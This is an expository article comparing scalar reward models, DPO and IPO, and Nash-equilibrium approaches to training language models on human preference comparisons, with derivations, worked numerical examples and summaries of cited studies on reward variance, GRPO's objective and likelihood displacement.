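# Scalar reward models, pairwise preferences and Nash equilibria: three ways to train language models on human comparisons

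## What do the three approaches share, and where do they part?

In pre-training, a language model learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text. This gives it broad knowledge but does not make it reliably answer questions helpfully. Later stages train it to do so, and one of them, preference training, relies on judgements by paid labelers, users or another language model about which of two answers is better. Developers can use these judgements in three ways. They can convert them into a score for each answer and train the model to score highly. They can work on pairs directly, either by fitting the model to the recorded choices or by rewarding answers that win comparisons. Or they can treat training as a game and look for a model that no rival beats on average. The three approaches share their data and many of their methods, and they differ in a few choices that are often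 not obvious from their usual names.

### One record of data

A record of preference data holds a prompt, two answers and a choice between them. Suppose the prompt is a question about why the sea has tides. One answer is correct and a page long; the other explains the moon's pull in three sentences and leaves out the sun. If a labeler picks the short one, the record contains the prompt, the short answer marked "chosen" and the long one marked "rejected". It does not contain the labeler's reason or, usually, the strength of the preference. Some labeling interfaces offer an eight-point scale, from strongly preferring one answer to strongly preferring the other, but Lambert notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that developers still reduce the result to a binary choice before training.

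Labelers often compare more than two answers at once. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) asked labelers to rank four to nine answers to each prompt. They then split each ranking into every possible pair, which produced 6 to 36 comparisons.

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained simulated robots and Atari players on human comparisons of video clips one or two seconds long. They collected comparisons rather than scores mainly because people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons. Contractors took three to five seconds over each comparison, and 700 comparisons were enough to train the robots nearly as well as the true reward did.

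The same team tested whether comparisons would still be useful if grades were perfect. They fitted the reward to the exact true total for each clip, and on the robotics tasks this worked much worse than fitting it to comparisons, probably because the totals varied so widely in size. On the Atari games, neither kind of feedback was consistently better. Human inconsistency is therefore only part of the reason to use comparisons, though this evidence comes from robots and video games, not essays. For text, Lambert gives a related intuition that people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write the good one. This is a reason to have people judge answers instead of writing them, but it supports grading as well as comparing.

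In a comparison, "chosen" means only "better than the other answer", and both answers may be wrong. People also disagree about which answer is better. Ouyang and colleagues found that their training labelers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, about as often as researchers labeling summaries had in an earlier project.

### From choices to probabilities

Because people disagree, the theory treats each recorded choice as a random draw. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) defines the preference for one answer over another as the probability that a randomly picked person prefers it. A single recorded choice cannot show whether 55% or 99% of people would have chosen the same answer.

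The Bradley–Terry model is the usual bridge from choices to scores. It assumes that every answer y to a prompt x has a score r(x, y), and that the chance of one answer beating another depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A score gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. Chess ratings use the same formula in different units, and a gap of 1 corresponds to about 174 Elo points. The chances depend only on the gap, so adding 5 to every score changes nothing.

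The assumption lets the formula predict the results of comparisons nobody has made. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, the gaps in score add up, and the formula predicts that A beats C 88% of the time. For the same reason, the formula rules out a cycle in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A.

(The 73% here and the labelers' 73% agreement are different quantities. If every pair divided people equally sharply, two random labelers would agree 73% of the time when about 84% of people preferred the same answer, which is a score gap of about 1.6.)

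### The model in training, and what holds it in place

Reinforcement-learning researchers call the thing they train a policy. Here the policy is the language model, and π(y | x) is the probability that it produces answer y given prompt x. Preference training starts from a model that already follows instructions tolerably well, usually because developers have fine-tuned it on good example answers. A frozen copy of that model serves as the reference policy, π_ref.

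Developers rarely let the policy move away from the reference for free. They subtract a KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) over the answers that the policy produces. A weight β sets the price. Suppose the policy has become ten times as likely as the reference to give a certain answer. The logarithm of ten is about 2.3, so with β at 0.1 that answer costs 0.23 points of score. The full objective is then

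maximise: average score − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy near the kind of answers on which the learned scores are accurate, and stops it from collapsing onto a single high-scoring reply. Much of the field keeps this template but replaces the "average score" with another quantity.

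Reinforcement learning is one way to optimise the objective. The policy writes an answer, the answer gets a numerical score, and an update makes high-scoring answers more likely. Ouyang and colleagues used PPO (proximal policy optimisation) for the update. A newer algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), samples a group of answers to the same prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If four answers score 1, 2, 2 and 5, the average is 2.5, so the update makes the last answer more likely and the others less likely. The survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) lists GRPO as a Bradley–Terry method. That fits its use with a learned reward model, but the update needs only a score for each answer, which could equally be the share of comparisons the answer wins.

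Reinforcement learning uses on-policy data, meaning answers sampled from the policy as it trains. Offline data are answers collected beforehand. Lambert points out that people who work with preference data use "on-policy" more loosely, for answers from the same family of models as the one being trained.

It also matters whether the answers and the human comparisons come from the current model. In InstructGPT, the policy wrote new answers throughout reinforcement learning, but most of the comparisons used to train the reward model were of earlier models' answers. When Christiano and colleagues gathered all their comparisons at the start of training, the learned reward captured only part of the true one. In Pong, the player sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long rallies.

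### Three questions that sort the methods

Developers can use the comparisons to learn a score, a pairwise probability or only the policy itself. In standard reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they train a reward model, which takes one answer and returns one number, and then train the policy to raise that number. A pairwise preference model instead takes two answers and returns the probability that the first is preferred. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) suggests starting with a language model prompted to choose between two answers, then refining it on human choices. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), from Rafailov and colleagues, trains only the policy, adjusting its probabilities until they account for the recorded choices.

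The methods differ in whether an answer must beat an opponent, and which one. RLHF and DPO need only a high score, which a separate model supplies in RLHF and the policy's probabilities imply in DPO. Azar and colleagues show why the opponent drops out. Under Bradley–Terry, an answer's average log-odds of beating any given opponent equal its own score minus the opponent's average score, and that average is the same whichever answer is being judged. Their own method, identity preference optimisation (IPO), replaces log-odds with the win rate and does not assume Bradley–Terry, so the opponent, which is the policy that produced the dataset, stays in the objective. Other methods use a single fixed answer per prompt, called the anchor, or draw the opponent from the policy in training. The choice matters a great deal once preferences can be cyclic, because the best answer then depends on the opponent.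 If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the best answer is B against C and C against A.

The methods differ in whether the policy generates new answers during training. Methods that use reinforcement learning require this, but DPO and IPO in their original form do not, so they need less compute.

| Method | What developers learn from the comparisons | Whom an answer must beat | New answers during training? |
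|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF with a reward model | A score for each answer | Nobody | Yes |
| DPO | Only the policy, whose probabilities imply a score | Nobody | No |
| IPO | Only the policy | A fixed opponent: the policy that produced the data | No |
| Pairwise judging against an anchor | The probability that one answer beats another | A fixed opponent: one answer per prompt | Yes |
| Nash-MD | The probability that one answer beats another | A blend of the current policy and the reference policy | Yes |

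Nash-MD, the algorithm of Munos and colleagues, is named after mirror descent, the optimisation technique it uses. At each step, the policy and the blend each generate an answer, and the preference model's comparison of the two provides the reward. The goal is a Nash policy, which wins at least half its comparisons, on average, against every other policy. Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024), in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, pursue nearly the same goal with self-play. Their algorithm samples several answers from the current policy and rewards each according to the share of the others it beats.

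The rows are closer than they look. Azar and colleagues note that reinforcement learning could also optimise the IPO objective, with an answer's win rate against the data-producing policy as its reward. If that policy always gave the same answer, this would amount to judging against an anchor. Feeding IPO fresh answers from the policy in training also changes the opponent, because the opponent is whatever policy produced the data. *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning* (2025) summarises a 2024 result by Calandriello and colleagues that minimising the IPO loss on such data is equivalent to seeking a Nash equilibrium by self-play. Deciding which row a training run belongs in therefore requires knowing where its answers came from as well as its loss function.

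Other authors classify these methods differently. Raheja and Pochhi use three axes: the preference model, the mechanism that keeps the policy near its reference, and the source of the data. Swamy and colleagues group DPO with the reward-based methods because its loss assumes an underlying score. That seems right as a statement about assumptions, but DPO trains no reward model, so an engineer counting how many models must fit in memory would classify it separately.

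### Two senses of "pairwise"

The disagreement over DPO arises partly because writers use "pairwise" in two senses. It can describe the data, and every method in the table learns from pairwise data. It can also describe a model or an objective, and here the methods differ. A reward model is trained on pairs but then scores each answer on its own, whereas a pairwise preference model always needs two answers as input. The same distinction applies to judges, the language models that evaluate answers in place of people. A pointwise judge grades one answer, while a pairwise judge picks between two.

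DPO has features of both the scalar and pairwise approaches. Its loss takes a chosen and a rejected answer together, but it fits the difference between two implied scores. Azar and colleagues identify two approximations in standard RLHF. The first is that a score for each answer can replace preferences between pairs, and the second is that a reward model trained on collected answers will still be accurate on the new answers the policy writes. DPO removes only the second, and they developed IPO to try to remove both. A pairwise preference model also avoids assuming a single score for each answer. Swamy and colleagues call it a strict generalisation because any set of scores implies a table of pairwise probabilities, but many such tables, including every one with a cycle, match no set of scores.

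### A short history

In 1952 Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published their model for ranking things from paired comparisons. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo had studied the same formula in the 1920s. In 2017 Christiano et al. used it to train deep neural networks on human choices, though not yet on language. Ouyang et al. extended the method to general instruction-following in 2022, and their labelers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. In May 2023 Rafailov et al. showed how to skip the reward model. Azar et al. posted their analysis that October, and Munos et al. first circulated the game formulation the same year. Swamy et al. followed with self-play in January 2024, and they trace the game's solution to work on voting from 1965. Rafailov et al. had described that solution in their review of earlier research, under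 the name "von Neumann winner", but built their own method on Bradley–Terry.

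## How does training on a scalar reward model work, and what does one score assume?

In standard RLHF, developers use the human comparisons only to fit the reward model, so the policy learns about people's preferences entirely from the one score that model gives each answer.

### Fitting the scores

Developers usually build the reward model from the same fine-tuned language model that the policy starts from. They replace the layer that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single score. The network represents the prompt and answer as a list of numbers (4,096 in the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA), and the score is a weighted sum of those numbers. In practice developers train the whole network. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* that training only the last layer would be logistic regression on the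 difference between the two answers' lists.

For each comparison the loss is

loss = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

where y_w is the chosen answer and y_l the rejected one. This is the negative logarithm of the probability that the Bradley–Terry model gives to the recorded choice. If the two scores are equal, the loss is 0.69. If the chosen answer leads by 2 it falls to 0.13, and if the chosen answer trails by 2 it rises to 2.13. The push on the scores is proportional to the probability that the model gave to the wrong choice (12% when the chosen answer leads by 2, 88% when it trails by 2), so training concentrates on the pairs that the model gets wrong.

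The loss depends only on the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt, so a developer could add a different constant to the scores for each prompt without changing the loss. Rafailov and colleagues prove that this is harmless for training, because two reward functions that differ only by a per-prompt constant imply the same choice probabilities and the same optimal policy. However, scores can't be reliably compared across prompts, so an answer that scores 5 on one prompt isn't necessarily better than an answer that scores 3 on another.

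### The optimal policy

For a single prompt, the KL-penalised objective is

J(π) = Σ π(y | x) [r(x, y) − β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))]

with the sum running over all possible answers. The policy that maximises it is

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) over all answers, which makes the probabilities add up to one. The proof is short. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(x, y) = β log(π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x). Putting this into the objective leaves

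J(π) = β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term does not depend on the policy. The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two policies are identical, so π* is the unique best choice.

Suppose the reference policy gives three answers with probabilities of 70%, 25% and 5%, and their scores are 0, 1 and 2. The optimum depends heavily on β:

| | Score 0 | Score 1 | Score 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
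| Reference policy | 70% | 25% | 5% |
| Optimum at β = 1 | 40% | 39% | 21% |
| Optimum at β = 0.5 | 13% | 35% | 52% |
| Optimum at β = 0.1 | 0% | 0.02% | 99.98% |

Each extra point of score multiplies an answer's odds by exp(1/β), which is about 2.7 at β = 1 and 22,000 at β = 0.1. If the reference policy gives an answer zero probability, its probability stays zero whatever its score.

Nobody can compute this optimum directly for a language model, because Z(x) is a sum over every text the model could write. Rafailov and colleagues note that even estimating Z(x) takes a lot of computation. Developers therefore approach the optimum by sampling answers and adjusting the policy a little at a time.

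### What PPO and GRPO do instead

In the standard method, developers subtract β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) from each answer's score and give PPO the result as its reward. PPO raises the probability of answers whose reward is higher than expected. A second network, trained alongside the policy, usually estimates the expected reward. PPO also clips each update, which removes the incentive to move far from the previous policy in a single step. The target is still π*, but reaching it takes enough small steps and good estimates.

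GRPO needs no second network, because it uses the group's average score as the expected score. In its original form, it also divides the difference between each answer's score and that average by the group's standard deviation. For the earlier group scoring 1, 2, 2 and 5, the standard deviation is 1.5, so the updates use −1, −0.33, −0.33 and 1.67. Scores of 10, 20, 20 and 50 would give the same values.

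That division changes the target. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, worked out where GRPO settles if one ignores clipping. For large groups they find

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) / (1 − A(x, y)/β)

where A is the standardised score, in place of the exponential formula. Dividing by the standard deviation amounts to multiplying β by it, so the penalty weakens as the policy's answers become more alike in score. GRPO's penalty term also has the gradient of a KL divergence with the two policies swapped. Removing the division and reweighting the penalty restores the standard objective. *f-GRPO and Beyond* (2026) derives an exponential of the standardised score, which is the form that Vojnovic and Yun obtain when they correct the penalty but keep the division.

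The difference can be large. With two possible answers and large groups, Vojnovic and Yun show that the higher-scoring answer ends up with a probability of at least 1/(1 + β²), however small its lead. At β = 0.04, a default they cite from Hugging Face's TRL training library, that minimum is 99.8%. Under the standard objective with the same β, a lead of 0.01 would move two answers that started out equally likely only to 56% and 44%. Real runs usually stop long before they converge, so this result describes the direction in which GRPO pushes a model more than where it typically ends up.

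### What one score assumes

Developers can fit scores to any set of comparisons, but the scores reproduce the choice probabilities only if all raters share one scale, majorities don't form cycles, and log-odds add up. The last condition means that if A leads B by 1 and B leads C by 1, A must lead C by 2, which is much stricter than ruling out cycles.

A population can break the additive rule even when every rater follows Bradley–Terry. Suppose half the raters see a score gap of 3 between A and B and again between B and C, while the other half are indifferent among all three. Across the whole population, A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time. Bradley–Terry then predicts that A beats C 88% of the time, but the true figure is only 75%, because the first half were already nearly unanimous on the smaller gaps and the other half still choose at random.

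A group's preferences can also form a cycle when each person's are consistent. Munos and colleagues give an example with three people. The first ranks A over B over C, the second B over C over A, and the third C over A over B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. If labelers compare all the pairs equally often, the best-fitting scores are equal, and the reward model predicts a 50-50 split for each pair when the real split is 67 to 33.

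Collecting more pairwise choices would not reveal the groups of raters behind such numbers. Raheja and Pochhi cite a result by Qin and colleagues that identifying the different types of rater in a population requires rankings of three or more answers.

### Getting the order right, or the probabilities

Some uses of a reward model require much weaker assumptions than Bradley–Terry. In best-of-N selection, a developer samples N answers to a prompt and keeps the highest-scoring one, so any reward model that ranks answers correctly will work. In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun and Shen (2024) argue that a reward model needs only to preserve the true ranking, a property they call order consistency, and that an ordinary binary classifier can also be trained to do this. They compared the alternatives in more than 12,000 experimental setups.

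Their argument is convincing for selection, but KL-penalised training also uses the spacing between scores. Changing the scores in the table above from 0, 1 and 2 to 0, 1 and 10 keeps the same ranking but, at β = 1, raises the third answer's share from 21% to 99.9%. If a reward model gets only the order of answers right, the trade-off between quality and closeness to the reference policy is largely arbitrary.

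Even when scores are correctly spaced, one policy can have a higher average score than another and still lose to it more than half the time. Munos and colleagues construct a case in which Bradley–Terry holds exactly and a weak, a middling and a strong answer score 0, 0.69 and 2.20. The policy can give the strong answer only if it gives the weak one twice as often. Mixing the two in that ratio yields an average score of 0.73, compared with 0.69 for always giving the middling answer. But the middling answer beats the mixture in 50.5% of comparisons. The margin is tiny and the constraint is artificial, although they note that a strong KL penalty could impose something close to it.

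### Why the choice of pairs matters

If Bradley–Terry holds, the choice of pairs affects only how quickly the scores become accurate. If it fails, the choice also affects the values the scores converge to, even with unlimited data. Munos and colleagues prove this for pairs of answers sampled from the same policy. The best-fitting scores reproduce each answer's average win rate against the sampled answers, but not necessarily its win rate against any particular answer. If the scores predict some of these individual win rates incorrectly, sampling the same answers in different proportions can change the scores.

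In the population where half the raters are indifferent, the fitted gap between A and C depends on which answers are sampled, even though the raters and their opinions stay the same. If nearly all the sampled answers are B, almost every informative comparison is between B and either A or C, and the gap is 1.95. If B is rare, labelers mostly compare A with C directly, and the gap is 1.09. Sampling can also change the order of the answers, because ranking by fitted score is equivalent to ranking by average win rate against the sampled answers. When all answers are sampled equally, this average win rate is the Borda score from voting theory.

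A common way of building datasets has a similar effect. Developers sample N answers, pick the best, and pair it with a random or the worst answer from the same batch. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) examines what scores such data produce when developers always identify the best answer correctly. In a simplified version where the rejected answer is drawn independently, the fitted score is the logarithm of a ratio: how often an answer appears as "best of N" divided by how often it appears in ordinary sampling. These scores rank answers correctly, but the gaps between them depend on N. If no single answer is very common, the gap between an answer at the 90th percentile and one at the median is about 0.6 when N is 2 and about 4.1 when N is 8. There is no such formula for the pairings developers use, but the fitted scores approach those of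 the simplified versions as N grows.

A larger N therefore gives clearer contrasts but fewer of the comparisons among middling answers that connect the top of the scale to the bottom. Pukdee and colleagues recommend a large N when labels are scarce and a small N when generating answers is the main constraint.

Other recent work studies how to choose pairs when the labeling budget is limited. Because human labels cost more than generated answers, Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, propose generating a large pool of answers and labeling only the most informative pairs. They analyse the policy that DPO would learn from those labels, and prove matching upper and lower bounds on how far it falls short of the optimum. In their experiments on film reviews and assistant dialogues, their selection method made better use of a given number of labels than common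 alternatives did. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) stresses that finding the most informative pair is a different task from finding the best answer. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) tested reward models trained on pairs selected by its method, using them to choose the best of eight answers to held-out prompts. Two larger reward models scored these choices higher than those made by reward models trained on pairs selected by existing methods.

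These savings are useful, but Han and colleagues' guarantees assume that labels follow Bradley–Terry. When they don't, a rule for choosing informative pairs also partly determines what the scores mean, which a designer who looks only at label efficiency could miss.

### What a single number makes easy

Much of the scalar approach's appeal is practical. Scoring 16 answers takes 16 calls to the reward model, whereas comparing every pair takes 120 comparisons. Developers can use the same reward model during training, for best-of-N selection afterwards, and for filtering new training data. Filtering is safest among answers to the same prompt, because a single cut-off across prompts depends on per-prompt constants that the comparisons do not determine.

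A score is also easy to combine with other rewards. If a program can check the final answer to a math problem or run tests on code, developers can add the result to the reward model's score, though they must choose how much weight to give each.

Perhaps most important, a reward model can score new answers from the policy that no person has seen. The policy can then learn from its current mistakes, whereas a fixed dataset contains only the mistakes of the models that wrote its answers.

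### Why a more accurate reward model can teach more slowly

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of pairs it ranks correctly. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) show in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that accuracy is a poor predictor of how fast a policy will improve. The policy learns from differences in score among the answers it is likely to write. If those answers all score about the same, the policy learns very slowly, even if the reward model ranks them perfectly.

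They measure this with reward variance, the variance of the scores across answers sampled from the policy. They prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the variance raised to the power −1/3, so if the variance is a thousand times smaller, the minimum time is ten times longer.

To test the idea, they trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, using a high-quality reward model as a stand-in for true human preferences. They trained five other reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own answers and previously collected ones. They made a sixth by compressing the stand-in's scores without changing their order. They first put all the rewards on a common scale, so the differences in variance don't just reflect different units.

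| Reward used for training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on collected answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's answers | 0.63 | 66% | 63% |
| Trained only on collected answers | 0.31 | 59% | 76% |
| True reward, squeezed together | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.26 | 100% | 100% |

Training on the squeezed reward, which was perfectly accurate, raised the true reward much more slowly than training on the less accurate models. Even training on the true reward was slower than training on one of the imperfect models for the first couple of epochs. Across the six reward models, improvement in true reward after one epoch had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's answers. Its correlation with an average of the two was highest, at 0.94. The theorem and the direct comparison are stronger evidence than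 these correlations, which come from only six models, one of them built to demonstrate the effect.

Accuracy still matters, because with longer training the imperfect rewards stopped helping sooner and the true reward could start to fall, which is called over-optimisation. Reward models that were accurate on collected answers but inaccurate on the policy's own answers worked poorly for training. In a second experiment with four public reward models, the least accurate one had the highest variance and produced the largest gains in its own score, but not in true reward. The best reward model also differed from one policy to another, so no single leaderboard can show which is best for every policy.

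GRPO's division by the standard deviation stretches small gaps back out, but this may not solve the problem. It would also stretch any errors in those gaps, and Razin and colleagues report that their conclusions carry over to GRPO.

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, looks at individual errors. It proves that a policy can get stuck on a mediocre answer if that answer starts out much more likely than the best one. In one simulation, the best answer had a reward of 1, a mediocre answer 0.8 and all the others −1. The policy first shifted its probability to the mediocre answer and stalled there. When the researchers wrongly gave the mediocre answer −1 as well, the policy moved directly to the best one.

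The same thing can happen with checkable rewards. Shang and colleagues trained a small Qwen model to satisfy two formatting constraints at once. When one constraint was much easier at the start, a policy given half credit for each could learn only the easy one, while a policy rewarded only for satisfying both could learn both. When they were about equally easy, both schemes tended to work.

They also tried to build a better test of reward models that ignores ranking errors unlikely to affect training. It usually predicted results better than plain accuracy did, but across 13 reward models and four policies, its correlation with the improvement in true reward stayed below 0.4. Best-of-N performance is also an unreliable guide to training results. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026), three reward models were about equally good at picking the best of several answers,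 but when PPO trained a policy on each, two of the three policies quickly got worse.

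## What changes when the policy is fitted directly to pairs?

The formula for the optimal policy lets developers train a policy without first training a reward model. DPO does this by training the policy directly with the loss that would otherwise train the reward model.

### Deriving the DPO loss

Rafailov and colleagues use the formula for the optimal policy π* in reverse, to express the score in terms of the policy:

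r(x, y) = β log(π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

Z(x) is the same for every answer to a prompt, and Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between two answers' scores, so the Z(x) terms cancel:

P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = σ(β log(π*(y₁ | x) / π_ref(y₁ | x)) − β log(π*(y₂ | x) / π_ref(y₂ | x)))

The last step is to put the policy in training, π, in place of the unknown π* and make the recorded choices as probable as possible:

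loss = −log σ(β log(π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)) − β log(π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)))

This is the reward-model loss with the network's score replaced by β log(π / π_ref), called the implicit reward. In the earlier example with scores of 0, 1 and 2, the optimal policy at β = 1 changed the probabilities of the three answers from 70%, 25% and 5% to 40%, 39% and 21%. Their implicit rewards are −0.56, 0.44 and 1.44, which are the original scores minus a constant.

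Training on each pair requires the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers under both the policy and the reference. The reference never changes, so developers can compute its two log-probabilities in advance. Lambert estimates in *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a chapter of the same textbook, that this halves peak memory use.

Each update pushes the chosen answer's log-probability up and the rejected one's down, but the two pushes interact, and both log-probabilities can fall. As in reward-model training, the loss gives little weight to pairs that the policy already ranks correctly by a wide margin. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weighting, the model could degenerate. For the reference model, they recommend the one that wrote the answers. If it is unavailable, they fine-tune a model on the chosen answers and use that.

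### The single score remains

DPO drops the reward network but keeps the assumption that each answer has one score. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, any set of scores has a policy whose implicit reward matches it up to a constant for each prompt. Rewriting scores as probabilities therefore doesn't change what Bradley–Terry can represent. Lambert thinks people often miss this because DPO seems to train a policy directly, when at its core it is learning a reward model.

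Azar and colleagues show that the match with RLHF holds even when people's choices do not follow Bradley–Terry. DPO's optimum is then the policy RLHF would reach using the best-fitting scores, provided these exist and are finite. In the earlier example of a majority cycle among three people, the best-fitting scores were equal, so DPO's optimum is the reference policy.

### When one answer always wins

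If answer A beats answer B in every comparison, no finite scores fit the data best. Bradley–Terry gives A a 100% chance of beating B only if A's score is infinitely higher, and the optimal policy then never gives B. This is true for every β, so the KL penalty no longer restrains the policy. Azar and colleagues make this their main objection to DPO.

Small samples make the problem common. Suppose 80% of people prefer A to B. If three labelers judge the pair, there is a 51% chance that all three choose A. A pair with only one judgement always looks unanimous.

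DPO's loss contains no separate penalty term. β only multiplies the log-probability ratios, so it determines how large a gap in log-probability the policy needs to reach a given loss. To reduce the loss to 0.13, the gap must widen by 2 when β is 1 and by 20 when β is 0.1. In both cases a wider gap would reduce the loss further, so a large β slows overfitting but doesn't limit it.

Azar and colleagues argue that RLHF is more robust on the same data because reward models do not fit unanimous choices perfectly. Developers regularise the reward models, which keeps the scores finite, so the KL penalty can balance them. This argument is plausible but is not an experimental result. Their experiments used toy problems. In one, each pair of three answers was compared once, and A beat both B and C, while B beat C. After 18,000 training steps, DPO chose A almost every time at every β they tried. Developers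 usually stop much earlier with real language models, and Lambert notes that DPO caught on only after people found that it needed surprisingly low learning rates.

### IPO and the fixed opponent

IPO replaces the unbounded score with a win rate, which cannot exceed 1. Its objective is

maximise: average win rate against μ − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where μ is the policy that produced the answers in the dataset. This is the standard objective with an answer's win rate against μ as its reward, so the optimal policy is proportional to π_ref(y | x) exp(win rate/β). Even a unanimous preference can now change the odds between two answers by a factor of at most exp(1/β).

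The formula also implies a target for every pair. Let h be the amount by which the policy has widened the log-probability gap between two answers, compared with the reference. At the optimum, h equals the difference between their win rates against μ, divided by β. Developers do not know those win rates, but Azar and colleagues prove that a simpler loss on the recorded choices has the same minimum:

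loss = (h(y_w, y_l) − 1/(2β))²

One choice between two answers can stand in for their win rates against a whole policy because h is the difference between two terms, one for each answer, and because each answer's opponent in the dataset is a random draw from μ. Averaging the choices that involve an answer therefore estimates its win rate against μ. The proof requires both answers to be independent draws from the same policy. If developers pair the best of several samples with the worst, the loss no longer corresponds exactly to a win rate against the policy that generated them.

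The difference from DPO is easiest to see with two answers that start out equally likely. With unlimited data and β = 1, the two methods settle at these probabilities:

| Share of people who prefer A | Probability of A under DPO | Probability of A under IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 52% |
| 80% | 80% | 57% |
| 99% | 99% | 62% |
| 100% | 100% | 62% |

Doubling β lowers the last IPO figure to 56% but leaves the last DPO figure at 100%. IPO gives a rise in the win rate from 50% to 51% the same weight as a rise from 98% to 99%, whereas DPO relies on log-odds, which give the second rise far more weight. Whether IPO's equal weighting is an improvement depends on whether near-unanimity in the data reflects a strong preference or a small sample.

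IPO restores a limit on the gap between two answers, but not on the policy's overall distance from the reference. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that both losses control the ratio of the two answers' probabilities but not how far each probability moves. Azar and colleagues' proof that IPO has a unique solution requires the dataset to cover every answer the reference policy could give. If there are three possible answers and the data include only two, infinitely many policies minimise the loss, because nothing determines the third answer's probability. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) proves that the KL divergence of such a policy from the reference can be unbounded.

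### SimPO and KTO

Many later methods change one component of DPO. SimPO removes the reference policy. It scores an answer by β times the answer's average log-probability per token, and its loss requires the chosen answer to outscore the rejected one by a set margin (*Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, 2025). Averaging stops long answers from scoring lower merely because they contain more tokens. It also makes the training score rank answers by the policy's own likelihood of generating them, which DPO's implicit reward often fails to do. *SimPO* (2024) reports better results than existing methods without a bias towards length.

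KTO replaces pairs with single answers, each labelled desirable or undesirable. These labels are much easier to collect from users than comparisons. The loss passes the log-ratio of the policy to the reference model through an S-shaped curve centred on a reference point, with separate weights for good and bad answers, as *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) describes. The design borrows from prospect theory, in which people weigh losses and gains differently. *KTO* (2024) reports that the method performed as well as or better than methods trained on pairs, and concludes that no single loss is best in every setting.

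### Both answers can become less likely

DPO's loss depends on the gap between two answers' log-probabilities, so it can fall while the preferred answer becomes less likely. Suppose β is 0.1 and the policy starts as a copy of the reference, with both answers at a log-probability of −10. During training the preferred answer falls to −12 and the rejected one to −20. The gap is now 8, so the difference in implicit reward is 0.8 and the loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.37, even though the preferred answer is 7.4 times less likely. If training had instead raised the preferred answer to −9 and left the rejected one at −10, the loss would have fallen only to 0.64.

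Probabilities must add up to one, so when both answers lose probability, other answers must gain it, and the data may contain no information about them. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement. It is harmless if the probability moves to equally good answers, such as rewordings of the preferred one.

They first trained models on a single prompt with one-word answers. The prompt contained a statement, and the model had to say whether it agreed. They fine-tuned three models on the preferred words, then trained each with DPO on one randomly chosen prompt, repeating this ten times for each pair of words. The preferred word's probability fell by at least 21 percentage points in every run. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 85% to 1% on average, and "Yes" was among the words that became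 more likely. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 99% to 3%, but variants such as "yes" became more likely, which did no harm. They found similar effects with IPO and in models trained without the initial fine-tuning.

Razin and colleagues base their explanation on how a language model represents words. Each word has an output vector, and a DPO update favours words whose vectors align with the preferred word's vector minus the rejected word's. The vectors for "No" and "Never" are similar, so subtracting one from the other removes much of what makes the words negative, and the remaining direction can favour an unrelated or opposite word. For longer answers, the model's internal representations of the text so far also matter, and the researchers used these to build a similarity measure called the CHES score. Among subsets of 512 pairs, those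 with higher CHES scores produced larger falls in the preferred answers' log-probability, while those with low scores made the preferred answers more likely. The number of edits separating the two answers did not predict the effect.

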